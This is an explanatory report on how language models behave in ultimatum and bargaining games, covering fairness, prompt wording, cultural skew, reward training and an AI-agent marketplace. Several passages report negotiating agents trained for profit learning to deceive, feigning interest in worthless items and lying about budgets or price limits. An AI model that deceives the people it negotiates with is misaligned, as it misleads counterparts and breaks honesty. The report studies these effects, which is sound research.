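Models are much stricter as onlookers. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, had people and models watch one player divide 30 points with another. The onlooker had 10 points and could wipe out the divider's earnings, which required giving up between 0 and 9 of those points. The researchers compared 1,017 people with GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, each playing under 1,017 different personas.

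All four models punished more than people did. People punished more as the division became more unequal and less as the price of punishing rose. The models' punishment jumped when the split moved from 15–15 to 16–14, then stayed about as high for more unequal splits. Price also affected the models less than it affected people, although o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which reason before answering, were more sensitive to it than the other two. GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more.

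Asking players to report their emotions also made people and models punish more. The effect was larger in three of the models than in people, and about the same in o3-mini. Researchers who add a question to measure a motive can therefore change the behaviour they want to explain.

The results for DeepSeek-R1 are hard to reconcile with a single preference for fairness. As a proposer in Polachek's experiment, where the prompt explained how to earn the most money, it offered 4 per cent on average. As an onlooker in Wu's, where the prompt showed an unfair act and offered a way to punish it, it punished people for keeping 16 points out of 30. The model may have learned both the payoff calculation and the fairness rule, and follow whichever the prompt makes more prominent.

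People do not seem to object to a language model refusing unfair offers on someone's behalf, although current models rarely do so. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports a survey in which respondents judged refusing a low offer to be as appropriate for a model acting on someone's behalf as for a person. They were less tolerant of a low offer in the dictator game when a model made it than when a person did.

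### How much depends on the prompt

Small differences in wording may explain some of the most striking results. When Araujo and Uhlig asked a model to advise a human proposer, they began the prompt with "I need your help with an economic problem", a sentence they left out when the model played for itself. Llama 3.3's offers were 72 points lower when it was advising. This may be because it was helping a person, or because the word "economic" led it towards textbook game theory.

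The responder prompts have a similar problem, because the question was what share a person *should* accept but what share the model *would* accept for itself. "Should" invites advice or a rule of fairness, while "would" invites a prediction. If Gu kept this wording, the change of verb could partly explain why the products set higher minimums for people than for themselves.

Even repeating an instruction can change a model's offers. All of Polachek's prompts opened by telling the model to respond as if it were human. One version repeated this near the end, which raised the offers of seven of the ten models. Ferraz and colleagues tried a prompt that described refusal as the responder's only chance to punish greed and spelled out what each personality should do. With this prompt, more selfish personalities accepted more often in most of the models tested, but all the models moved further from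 human acceptance rates.

Researchers can also use this sensitivity to make models behave more like people. Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (*Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, 2025) gave models personas based on the recorded behaviour of individual people. Simulated play came closer to the human results, particularly for responders. Such personas may be useful for simulating an experiment, but a shopping agent has none unless a developer or user supplies one.

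The sums in these games are only numbers in a prompt, so a larger personal loss cannot explain why Llama 3.3 demands a larger share of $10,000 than of $10. A better test would let an agent spend its principal's money, or train the agent in an environment where refusals reduce its reward.

Repeating a prompt thousands of times gives a precise estimate of how one model answers one question, but provides little evidence about other models or other wordings. Ferraz and colleagues collected about 170,000 responder decisions from 17 models, so for conclusions about models in general, their sample size is closer to 17 than to 170,000.

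All of these results come from models older than Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Gemini's average offer changed by 36 points between two earlier versions under the same prompt, so these results are a poor guide to the exact offers or minimums of current models. A firm that wants to know whether its agent will refuse a bad deal should test that agent with its real instructions and a range of actual offers.

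## Whose sense of fairness do language models reproduce?

A language model could acquire a sense of fairness from at least three sources. The first is the haggling, complaints and advice of ordinary people in its training text, which show how some population behaves. The second is published research in the same text, including reports that people often refuse low offers in the ultimatum game. The third is the preferences of the people who rate its answers in post-training.

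These sources can lead to different behaviour. Suppose a seller offers a buyer's agent only $20 of the $100 surplus on a used bicycle. An agent that had learned from real hagglers might refuse. An agent that had learned only from the published experiments might refuse $20 in the ultimatum game but accept it for the bicycle, because the sale doesn't resemble an experiment. An agent shaped mainly by its raters would do whatever they thought a good assistant should do.

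### Early matches with human data

In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Gati Aher and two colleagues had OpenAI models play the ultimatum game by predicting whether a named person, such as Ms. Huang, would accept an offer from another, such as Mr. Wagner. The largest model they used for this game, text-davinci-002, almost always accepted half or more and rarely accepted 10 per cent or less, much as people do.

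Other results look less like human behaviour. The model's simulated men accepted $2 out of $10 from a woman 60 per cent of the time, while simulated women accepted the same offer from a man only 20 per cent of the time. Experiments with people don't consistently find such a gap, so the model may have learned a stereotype.

Aher and colleagues knew that the models' training data almost certainly included accounts of the classic experiments, so they wrote new versions of three of the four they used. They did not write a new version of the ultimatum game, so the close match in that game could reflect human behaviour or published reports of it.

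Mei and colleagues also compared ChatGPT with human players in a 2024 paper. They found that it avoided selfish choices and was more generous than people, according to González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja in *LLMs Can Model Non-WEIRD Populations*. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) A model that simply copied average human behaviour would not be more generous than people. The extra generosity might come from raters who prefer generous answers, though the comparison doesn't test this.

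### Learned fairness or a remembered experiment?

Researchers can test whether a model is recalling an experiment by changing the game. If they change only the names and the story, a model that has only memorized the experiment should stop behaving like the human participants. If they change the payoffs, that model should keep giving the famous answer even when it no longer makes sense.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve open models on a version of the ultimatum game in which a responder who refuses gets 40 points out of 100 instead of nothing. A responder who wants points should now refuse anything below 40, and one who dislikes being behind has even more reason to. The models received nine fixed offers from 10 to 50 points, twenty times each. Offers of 30, 33 and 37 are the most informative because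 people usually accept them in the ordinary game, so a model that reproduces the human result would accept them and one that works out the payoffs would refuse. At 10 or 50, both models would make the same choice.

Only one of the twelve models put its threshold at 40, as the new payoffs required. Among the other eleven, two moved their thresholds part of the way and two moved them in the wrong direction. Three never had a threshold, and had learned neither the human pattern nor the arithmetic. The clearest sign of recall in the experiment came from another model, which had no threshold in the ordinary game but adopted one at the usual human level when the payoffs changed.

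The successful model was also the only one trained to reason, which suggests that reasoning helps, but one example isn't enough to establish that. Tak and colleagues provide some further support, finding that reasoning before answering made choices more consistent with maximising expected value across several model families. The reasoning model they studied most closely showed little of people's tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Reasoning may therefore weaken habits that a model learned from human text.

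Changing only the description of a game also affects how models behave. Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, described seven games, including the ultimatum game, in many ways without changing the payoffs. They fitted a simple rule that predicted a model's choices from the payoffs under some descriptions, then tested it on a description they had left out. The rule often predicted choices less well than one fitted directly to the new description. The five models tested included GPT-4.1-nano, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, which was the most consistent.

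This doesn't prove that the models lack a human sense of fairness, because people also respond to how a situation is described. A norm may apply to a sale between strangers but not to a gift between friends. To find out whether the models respond as people do, researchers would have to give people the same descriptions. Some changes in a description, however, are too trivial for any norm to explain their effect. Bin Tareaf found that listing two actions in the opposite order lowered one model's rate of cooperation by 58 percentage points.

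### Western opinions, but not Western bargaining

In *Which Humans?* (2023), Atari, Xue and colleagues put questions from the World Values Survey to OpenAI's GPT. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and compared them with those of 94,278 people in 65 countries. Joseph Henrich, who led the experiments in fifteen small-scale societies, co-wrote the paper.

GPT's answers most resembled those of people in the United States and Uruguay, and least resembled those of people in countries such as Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan. Across the 49 countries with a measure of cultural distance from the United States, the resemblance fell as that distance grew, with a correlation of −0.70. But GPT was still an outlier, because part of the pattern in its answers was unlike any country's.

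IT Brief Australia reported in March 2026 that Atari's team had later repeated the analysis with newer models and with the questions in Spanish, and that the results barely changed. The skew therefore doesn't come only from asking in English. Atari and colleagues attribute it mainly to the training text, since people in poorer countries are less likely to be online and to have their writing collected. They also ask whose feedback shapes the models, because societies disagree about what is offensive or harmful.

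A model can share Americans' opinions without bargaining like them. In *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino first ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro without personas. The models typically offered 40 or 50 coins out of 100, which is close to what students offer. As responders, they accepted nearly every offer above 20 coins, whereas people became more willing to accept only gradually as offers rose towards half. If raters liked agreeable answers, we would expect both generous offers and easy acceptance, but human writing about fairness could also explain the offers.

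### Bargaining in Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati

If models learned each community's norms from its own writing, switching languages might bring out different norms. Sinha, Kumar and colleagues tested this in *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) with GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They paired different models and told both to bargain only in a given language. The table shows the averages over 360 ultimatum games in each language.

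| Language | First offer, out of 100 | Proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|
| English | 43.3 | 93.1% |
| Hindi | 45.1 | 88.3% |
| Gujarati | 43.2 | 84.4% |
| Punjabi | 38.0 | 86.7% |

The low Punjabi offers and the lower acceptance rates in Punjabi and Gujarati are unlikely to be due to chance, and they also appeared when Sinha's team reworded the instructions. But the experiment included no human speakers of these languages, so the differences could come from norms or from how well the models handle each language. The games could also continue for several turns, so responders gave up less by refusing than they would in the standard game. The gap between English and Punjabi offers, about 5 points, is also small compared with the variation within each language (a standard deviation of 11 to 15 points).

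Translations can also introduce differences by accident. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that the prompt language affected how cooperation changed with the size of the payoffs. But the Arabic and Chinese prompts described the goal differently from the others, so the paper does not treat the result as linguistic or cultural.

### Why one average is not a population

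A model can match the average human acceptance rate and still be much easier to exploit. Suppose a seller offers 100 shoppers $20 out of $100 each, and 40 of them always refuse such offers while 60 always accept. If the seller makes the same offer to 100 copies of a model that refuses at random 40 per cent of the time, about 60 will accept, just as with the shoppers. But if the seller repeats the offer up to twice more to anyone who refuses, about 94 of the copies will have accepted, compared with the same 60 shoppers.

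Many experiments can't detect this problem because they use the same simulated person in every run. The spread in the answers comes from randomness in how the model picks words. Among people, most of the variation is between individuals, even within one society.

Kitadai and colleagues designed their personas to restore the missing variation. They based each persona on one of 1,000 people in the United States who had made choices for real money in a survey. The measured traits included altruism, patience, attitudes to risk and willingness to punish. The researchers measured how far the simulated offers and acceptances were from those in a separate human experiment. With the best set of traits for each model, this distance fell by 58 to 69 per cent for responders but only 14 to 33 per cent for proposers.

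The improvement for responders is real, but it arose partly because two of the traits, willingness to punish and dislike of having less than others, already contained much of the information needed to predict a refusal. A proposer also has to guess what a stranger will accept, and the survey did not measure such beliefs directly. Gemini's responders matched people less well with all 21 traits than with six, perhaps because the model took the descriptions too literally. Since all the traits came from one country, the method has so far shown only that a model can imitate differences among Americans.

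### People refuse more when they are training an AI

Even a model that copied its training data perfectly might not learn how people normally behave, because people can change their behaviour when they know a model will learn from it. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had 213 people respond to offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Each played 24 rounds, half with an AI as proposer and half with another person. About half the participants learned that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session. They refused more offers of $1 to $3 than the other participants did, but accepted higher offers at about the same rate.

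These participants might have refused unfair offers so that the AI would later make them better ones. Treiman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which some people trained an AI that only others would meet, and those people also refused more unfair offers. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024) reports five experiments by the same researchers, each with roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. People refused more unfair offers whether or not they could benefit from the training. They continued to do so when they played again knowing that nobody would use their choices for training, which suggests that refusing had become a habit.

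Teaching an AI fairness cost these participants very little. In the first experiment, they were paid 5 per cent of what they earned in one randomly chosen round. Refusing $3 cost them 15 cents if that round was chosen, or less than a cent on average. People might be less willing to refuse money to teach an AI fairness if it cost them a day's pay.

The raters who help with post-training also know that a model will learn from their answers. If they act like Treiman's participants, they will teach it a stricter standard of fairness than they normally follow. The AI in the experiments was a proposer, so it would learn to make better offers. A responder trained to imitate the same choices would refuse more often than people usually do. Most of the models that Araujo and Uhlig tested would accept lower offers than people would, so if raters had this effect, something else in training outweighed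 it.

People don't always teach chatbots to be fair. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users deliberately taught it to write racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

### Can a model reproduce the differences between societies?

González Bonorino and colleagues made the most direct attempt by simulating members of six small-scale societies: the Hadza, Machiguenga, Tsimane, Aché, Orma and Yanomami. They searched the web for descriptions of each society, used a language model to turn the results into a cultural profile, and told GPT-3.5 to answer as a typical member. The agent accepted or rejected every split from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10, with 100 repetitions.

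The profiles changed the answers, but not enough to match the field data. Most of the agents favoured an offer of 60 per cent, as ChatGPT did without any profile. In the field, the average offer was below half in all five societies with data. *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the agents also refused more offers than the real people did. The researchers suggest that the profiles may reflect how these societies have changed as they became more involved in markets. A simpler explanation is that GPT-3.5 kept to its default offer of 60 per cent.

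Some differences did go in the direction the researchers expected. In the dictator game, the Machiguenga agent agreed to give nothing 20 times out of 100, compared with 3 times for the Aché agent. But the researchers know of no dictator experiments with either society that could be used to check this result. The Yanomami agent agreed to only 4 of 1,100 proposed divisions in that game. A real dictator has to choose some division, so these answers don't describe how a Yanomami person would play.

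The profiles came mostly from Western authors, in sources such as Wikipedia and *National Geographic*. González Bonorino and colleagues also acknowledge that the published field results may have been in the model's training data, so even a close match would have been weak evidence. PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* reports that when researchers asked several models about moral concerns in different countries, the models missed much of the diversity and overestimated the concerns of people in Western countries.

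The models have different defaults, and a persona or a change of language can shift their answers, but nobody has shown that these shifts match the real differences between societies. González Bonorino and colleagues propose a better test: build an agent to represent a people nobody has studied, record its choices, and then run the experiment in the field. The test would be most convincing in a society with an unusual norm, like that of the Au and Gnau, who often refuse offers of more than half. A model that simply defaults to generous, nearly even splits would not predict such refusals.

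## What changes when AI systems are trained to win negotiations?

In experiments, language models trained to maximise their payoff in negotiations usually took more of the surplus than they had before training, and some became less honest. Models trained this way can learn to refuse an offer to get a better one, but payoff alone gives them no reason to refuse a profitable final offer.

### What the agent sees, says and earns

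Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a buyer based on Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba. The buyer sees the product description, the list price, its own budget and the conversation so far, but not the seller's cost. On each turn it writes private reasoning, a message to the seller and a formal move, such as an offer of $35. The seller is a copy of the same model but does not learn, and the software stops it from selling below cost.

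The reward comes only at the end. If the buyer's budget is B, the seller's cost is C and they agree on a price P, the buyer earns

R = (B − P)/(B − C),

which is its share of the surplus. With a budget of $50 and a cost of $30, a price of $35 earns 0.75. Ending without a deal earns 0, and offering more than the budget earns −1.

During training, the model attempts the same negotiation several times. Attempts that earn more than the average across these attempts become more likely, and those that earn less become less likely.

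What the agent learns depends on its partners. Suppose the agent proposes how to divide $100, tries three offers, and receives the fraction it keeps as its reward.

| Offer | Reward if partners accept anything | Difference from average | Reward if partners refuse less than $30 | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.9 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.4 |
| $30 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | +0.3 |
| $50 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.5 | +0.1 |

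When partners accept any offer, the agent offers $10 more often. This raises its average payoff above 0.7, the payoff from offering $30, so the $30 offer also starts to become less common. When partners refuse less than $30, the agent stops offering $10. The other two offers then average 0.6, so the $50 offer, which pays 0.5, becomes less common and the agent settles on $30.

Researchers often train a negotiating system against a fixed partner, because a partner that is also learning keeps changing which strategies work. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) trains the proposer this way in a version of the ultimatum game with counter-offers. The fixed responder can't learn to demand more, however low the offers become.

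### A partner that gives in too easily

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) showed what can go wrong when the training partner concedes too easily. Two negotiators divided a few books, hats and balls. Each side valued the items differently and didn't know the other's values. The whole set was worth 10 points to each side, and both got nothing if they failed to agree.

Lewis and his co-authors first trained a small neural network to imitate 5,808 conversations between people. It compromised too readily, so they used rewards to train a copy that negotiated against the original. They also built a version that simulated how the conversation might continue before choosing each message. The scores below count failed deals as zero.

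| Agent | Score against the imitator | Deals | Score against people | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 87.9% | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| With reward training | 7.1 | 89.9% | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| With reward training and simulation | 8.3 | 94.4% | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Reward training helped agents a great deal against a model that had learned to imitate human conversations, but it slightly lowered their average score against people. The trained agents often repeated the same demand in new words, which worked on the imitator. People were more likely to walk away with nothing than give in to a partner who wouldn't compromise, and the imitator did not reproduce this readiness to refuse.

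The agents also learned to feign interest in items worth nothing to them. In one conversation, only the two hats had any value to the agent. It first asked for the hats and four worthless books, then gave up the books as if making a concession. It got both hats and the maximum 10 points, while the person got 6. The people in the training data had generally been honest, and nobody had programmed the agent to deceive.

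Fu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Language Model Negotiation with Self-Play and In-Context Learning from AI Feedback*, tried to improve negotiators without changing the models. Two language models bargained, a third critiqued, and the prompt for each new attempt included material from earlier rounds. Only the stronger models improved with this method.

### What language models gain from reward training

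Liu's buyer improved far more than that. Before training, it closed 73 per cent of possible deals and got 24 per cent of the surplus in those it closed. After training, it closed 92 per cent and got 84 per cent of the surplus. GPT-5.4, which had no special training for the task, closed as many deals but got only 44 per cent of the surplus.

Early in training, the buyer learned to open with very low offers. The seller refused so often that many talks failed, so the buyer raised its opening offers and the deal rate recovered. Later the buyer lowered them again and still reached a deal in about 90 per cent of talks. Liu and colleagues credit better persuasion, though the buyer may also have learned which low offers this particular seller would eventually accept.

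The advantage shrank against unfamiliar partners. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained buyer's share fell to 41 per cent, and a quarter of its talks failed. A GPT-5.4 buyer got only 18 per cent from the same seller, but fewer than a tenth of its talks failed. When Liu's team told the seller to refuse nearly everything, the trained buyer got 13 per cent and the other models got almost nothing.

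In another experiment, Liu, Chen and colleagues (*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, 2026) trained a seller that talked separately to three buyers with different hidden budgets. The buyers were fixed models already trained to protect their own money, and the seller couldn't send enough messages to bargain fully with all three. Over the course of training, the seller's profit rose from about 5 per cent of the gap between its cost and the list price to 68 per cent. It also learned to find the buyer with the largest budget, who ended up with 97 per cent of the deals. An agent trained this way will charge people more because they can pay more.

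*Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026) reports smaller gains for sellers based on Google's Gemma 4. The sellers negotiated contracts with seven to ten terms, and each seller's score could range from 0 for its worst contract to 1 for its best. The researchers trained them against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini as buyers, then tested them against Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra.

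The average improvement ranged from almost nothing to 0.09, depending on model size and learning rate. A mid-sized seller rose from 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.52 for Sonnet 5 and 0.50 for Terra as sellers. But one of the smallest sellers, trained at a very high learning rate, gained mainly against Terra, which belongs to the same model family as its training partners. The experiment included only one buyer from each family, so it can't show whether the shared family explains that gain.

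The two largest sellers gained more than the buyers lost, so the two sides together were better off. The buyers' losses equalled about 90 per cent of those sellers' gains with slower learning, but only about half with faster learning. When a contract has several terms, an agent can gain by finding better trades as well as by bargaining harder.

### Does training for profit make agents less honest?

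In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) measured honesty alongside profit. In each round, a buyer and a seller sent messages and named a price at the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B as buyer, as seller or as both, and rewarded it only for its own profit.

Against the untrained model, training the buyer lowered the average price by 45 per cent of the surplus, and training the seller raised it by 35 to 47 per cent. In one version, the average price was above the untrained buyer's limit, so buyers typically paid more than the item was worth to them.

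GPT-5.2 rated how truthfully the agents spoke about their own limits, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for helping the other side at their own expense. Training lowered the buyer's rating by 0.35 points and the seller's by up to 0.72. But models without this training also misled their partners. In a separate test, five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, averaged about 1.0 to 1.3 when they knew more than the other side. A second AI judge gave different scores but ranked the experiments in almost the same order.

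When the researchers turned off the messages, the trained buyer's effect on the price almost disappeared. The trained seller still got high prices without messages, but in one setting its deal rate fell from 63 per cent to 2.5 per cent.

When one model was trained in both roles against itself, prices moved in the seller's favour rather than settling at an even split, and fewer deals closed. In some settings, the two sides together got 14 per cent less of the available surplus than untrained copies did.

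In Liu's transcripts, the trained agents also make false statements about their limits. The trained buyer, which had a budget of $56, told a seller that it couldn't pay more than $30, and the seller accepted that price. The trained seller told a buyer that it couldn't accept less than the $34.99 list price for an item that cost it $18.75. Neither agent's reward penalized lying. People bluff about their limits too, but a company that deploys such an agent would be making these claims to every customer.

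### What payoff training does to refusal

In a one-off ultimatum game, a responder trained only to maximize its money should learn to accept any positive offer, because refusing earns nothing. None of the language-model experiments above tested this directly, because they either trained the proposer or allowed further offers.

If the talks can continue, refusing may pay. Suppose an agent has an offer worth 0.2 and thinks that refusing will lead to a deal worth 0.5 with probability π, and otherwise to no deal. If a failed deal earns −λ, refusing is better when

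0.5π − λ(1 − π) > 0.2.

With λ = 0, the agent should refuse if it expects a better than 40 per cent chance of getting the better deal. Tabacof and Joglekar set λ at 0.3, which raises the threshold to 62.5 per cent. Their sellers also did worse by walking away than by accepting the worst possible contract. A developer can therefore make an agent more or less willing to refuse by changing the reward for a failed deal.

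In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of imitation and reward. They first trained Qwen3 models to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, then rewarded them for the surplus they obtained from GPT-4.1. Imitation made the 14-billion-parameter seller much more selective, and the proportion of possible deals it closed with GPT-4.1 fell from 97 per cent to 49. Reward training then raised that proportion to 99 per cent, but the seller's share of the surplus ended at about 40 per cent, almost where it had started.

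Imitation had the opposite effect in Lewis's experiment and made the agent give in too easily. Whether imitation makes an agent tough depends on whom it is trained to imitate and how the model behaved before that training.

Bergemann and colleagues attribute the loss of selectivity to their reward, which was positive for a profitable deal and zero for walking away. This can't be the full explanation, because their 8-billion-parameter buyer closed about 70 per cent of possible deals with GPT-4.1 both before and after reward training, yet its share of the surplus fell from 41 per cent to 20. The training evidently also failed to preserve bargaining skills that would have earned more.

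The same reward did not teach agents to avoid losses. A seller with a cost of $100 that accepted $90 received a reward of 0 for the outcome, the same as if it had made no deal. When no price could benefit both sides, the smaller seller made a deal with GPT-4.1 in 0.5 per cent of negotiations after imitation and 4 per cent after reward training. With o3-mini, which was not in its training, the rate rose from 0.25 per cent to 6.5 per cent.

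Both of Liu's rewards included a penalty of −1 for breaking a price limit, and the agents soon learned to stay within the limits. Offers above the buyer's budget fell from 10 per cent of negotiations to 0.1 per cent, and the seller's attempts to sell below cost fell from about 25 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Payoff training can therefore teach an agent to refuse deals that would lose it money. Refusing $20 because the other side keeps $80 is different, because the agent gives up $20 by refusing.

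### Does longer reasoning make models less generous?

Many recent models reason at length before answering, a skill developers often train by rewarding correct solutions to problems in subjects such as mathematics. Two groups report that such models cooperate less. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, connect reasoning with greater selfishness. Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found that reasoning models become free-riders in public goods games, keeping their own money while sharing in what others contribute.

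In bargaining, however, models that reason often reach more agreements. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 closed more deals than any of the other four models in Bergemann's tournament, with a deal rate of 98 per cent as a buyer and 96 per cent as a seller. It also took the largest share of the surplus in both roles. Liu's team tested five buyer models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised the deal rate for four of them, and GPT-5.4's rate rose from 84 to 92 per cent.

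These findings are compatible, because contributing to a public good costs the contributor money, while a deal can benefit both sides. A model can also close deals without being considerate. When no price could benefit both sides, o3 as a buyer got GPT-4.1 to sell at a loss in 11.5 per cent of negotiations.

### Putting fairness into the reward

Developers can also reward fairness directly. In 2018, Edward Hughes and colleagues added the Fehr-Schmidt penalties for earning more or less than others to the rewards of agents in two resource-sharing games, and the agents cooperated more. In 2025, Elizaveta Tennant and colleagues trained a small language model on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with moral rewards. One version penalised the model for betraying a partner who had cooperated, and another rewarded the total payoff of both players. The model learned to cooperate more, and some of this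 carried over to other games.

Neither study was about bargaining, but the same kind of reward would change what a responder learns. With a weight of α = 1 on receiving less than the proposer, a responder would learn to refuse anything below a third of the sum, even as a final offer. The effect depends on the details of the fairness term, though. When Zhang and colleagues gave both of their simulated learners a bonus for equal payoffs, responders became more willing to accept 30 per cent.

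*Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) uses supervised fine-tuning instead, training models on examples of choices that a selfish or a moral player would make. Its ultimatum game allows only an equal or an unequal split, so it can show whether a model refuses the unequal one but not the smallest offer the model would accept.

### When two fair agents fail to agree

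Developers who add fairness to the reward must each choose a definition, and their definitions may differ. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when agents trained on different definitions interact. In one of their games, two players repeatedly choose B or S and earn nothing unless their choices match. The table shows the average payoffs per round under three possible agreements.

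| Agreement | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total | Smaller payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose B | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose S | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| A shared coin toss decides | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Choosing B gives the largest total payoff, and choosing S does the most for the worse-off player. The coin toss gives the largest product of the two payoffs, which makes it the Nash bargaining solution. All three are reasonable, but if one agent insists on B and the other on S, both get nothing in every round.

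Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents usually cooperated. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse if they had learned the same notion of fairness, and much worse if they had learned different ones.

Some of the agents had no explicit fairness rule. Their training method accounted for how the other player would learn, and separate runs settled on different agreements. Two companies could therefore end up with incompatible agents even if both trained them only for payoff.

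Agents may also treat a different notion of fairness as cheating. In another game, two players moved around a grid collecting coins. Collecting certain coins together gave the highest total but favoured one player. An agent trained to promote equality sometimes let the disadvantaged player take a different coin alone. An agent trained to maximise the total punished some of these moves as violations.

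Stastny's team then built agents that each accepted a list of several fairness rules. If an agent's partner is following another rule on the agent's list, the agent picks again at random from that list. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of its rules. In the B or S game, pairs of these agents failed to coordinate only when their lists had no rule in common.

This flexibility makes an agent exploitable. If Player 1 would accept either B or S and Player 2 accepts only S, they choose S. Player 1 then earns 2 instead of 4, which is still better than nothing. But Player 2's developer gains by building a stubborn agent, and if Player 1's developer does the same, both agents earn nothing.

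The agents in these experiments knew each other's payoffs and chose from a short list of rules the researchers had written. Commercial negotiators usually don't know the other side's payoffs or which rules it might consider fair, so they would find it harder to tell whether a refusal is principled or an attempt to get more.

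## How do AI agents divide the gains when they haggle freely?

When AI agents haggle in words, those running on stronger models usually get better prices, and opening prices strongly affect the outcome. A refusal seldom shows that an agent objects to the split, since refusing can bring another offer. The buyer's and seller's limits are usually private, so neither side can tell how evenly a price divides the gains.

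A researcher who knows the least the seller will take (s) and the most the buyer will pay (b) can calculate how a deal divides the surplus. At a price p, the seller's share is (p − s)/(b − s), and the buyer gets the rest. Liu's team used the buyer's share as a reward.

In an experiment at the AI company Anthropic, a stronger model sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and a weaker one sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Suppose the seller would have taken $30 and the buyer would have paid up to $80 (these limits are invented), so the surplus was $50. At $65, the seller gets $35 of the surplus, or 70 per cent, and the buyer gets 30 per cent. At $38, the seller gets only $8, or 16 per cent.

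### A market for colleagues' belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when AI agents traded the belongings of 69 of the company's employees. Each person had $100 to spend. Claude, Anthropic's model, first interviewed them for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, what prices they wanted, and how their agent should behave. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals in a Slack channel, and no human could step in or approve a deal.

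Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of being represented by Opus or by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Participants didn't learn how the markets differed or which one counted until they had answered a survey. Agents in the market that counted, which was all Opus, made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then met to exchange the goods.

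In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus made about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. Forty-four items sold in both mixed markets, once by Opus and once by Haiku, and Opus got $3.64 more for them on average. An Opus seller got $65 for a lab-grown ruby by asking for $60 and letting several buyers bid it up. Selling the same ruby, Haiku asked for $40 and came down to $35.

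Anthropic estimates from all 782 deals in the four markets that an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and that an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each gap is 12 or 13 per cent of the average price of about $20. The estimates could be somewhat too high if Opus was also better at finding promising deals. A simpler comparison exaggerates the gap between buyers much more. Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a difference of $5.55, but they weren't selling the same things to both.

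Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* reports a smaller gap in retail negotiations, where buyers with weaker agents paid about 2 per cent more than they would have with evenly matched agents. It also describes an agent whose user hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone. The agent bargained the price down from $1,000 to $900 and bought the phone, so its user lost $400 in surplus despite the discount.

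The people with weaker agents in Project Deal didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other), and the average was 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents. Satisfaction was slightly higher with Opus, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

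An average near the middle of this scale could hide discontent. If the two ends stood for the buyer and the seller, deals that were unfair to Haiku buyers and deals that were unfair to Haiku sellers would cancel out. The rankings don't have this problem, and they also show little sign that people noticed the difference. Participants could compare what they had bought and sold in all four markets, but they probably cared more about which items they got than about two or three dollars. They were also colleagues spending their employer's money, and one told Claude that it was important not to seem like a haggler. People who hire an agent to buy a car may look more closely at the price.

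### Does it help to tell an agent to be tough?

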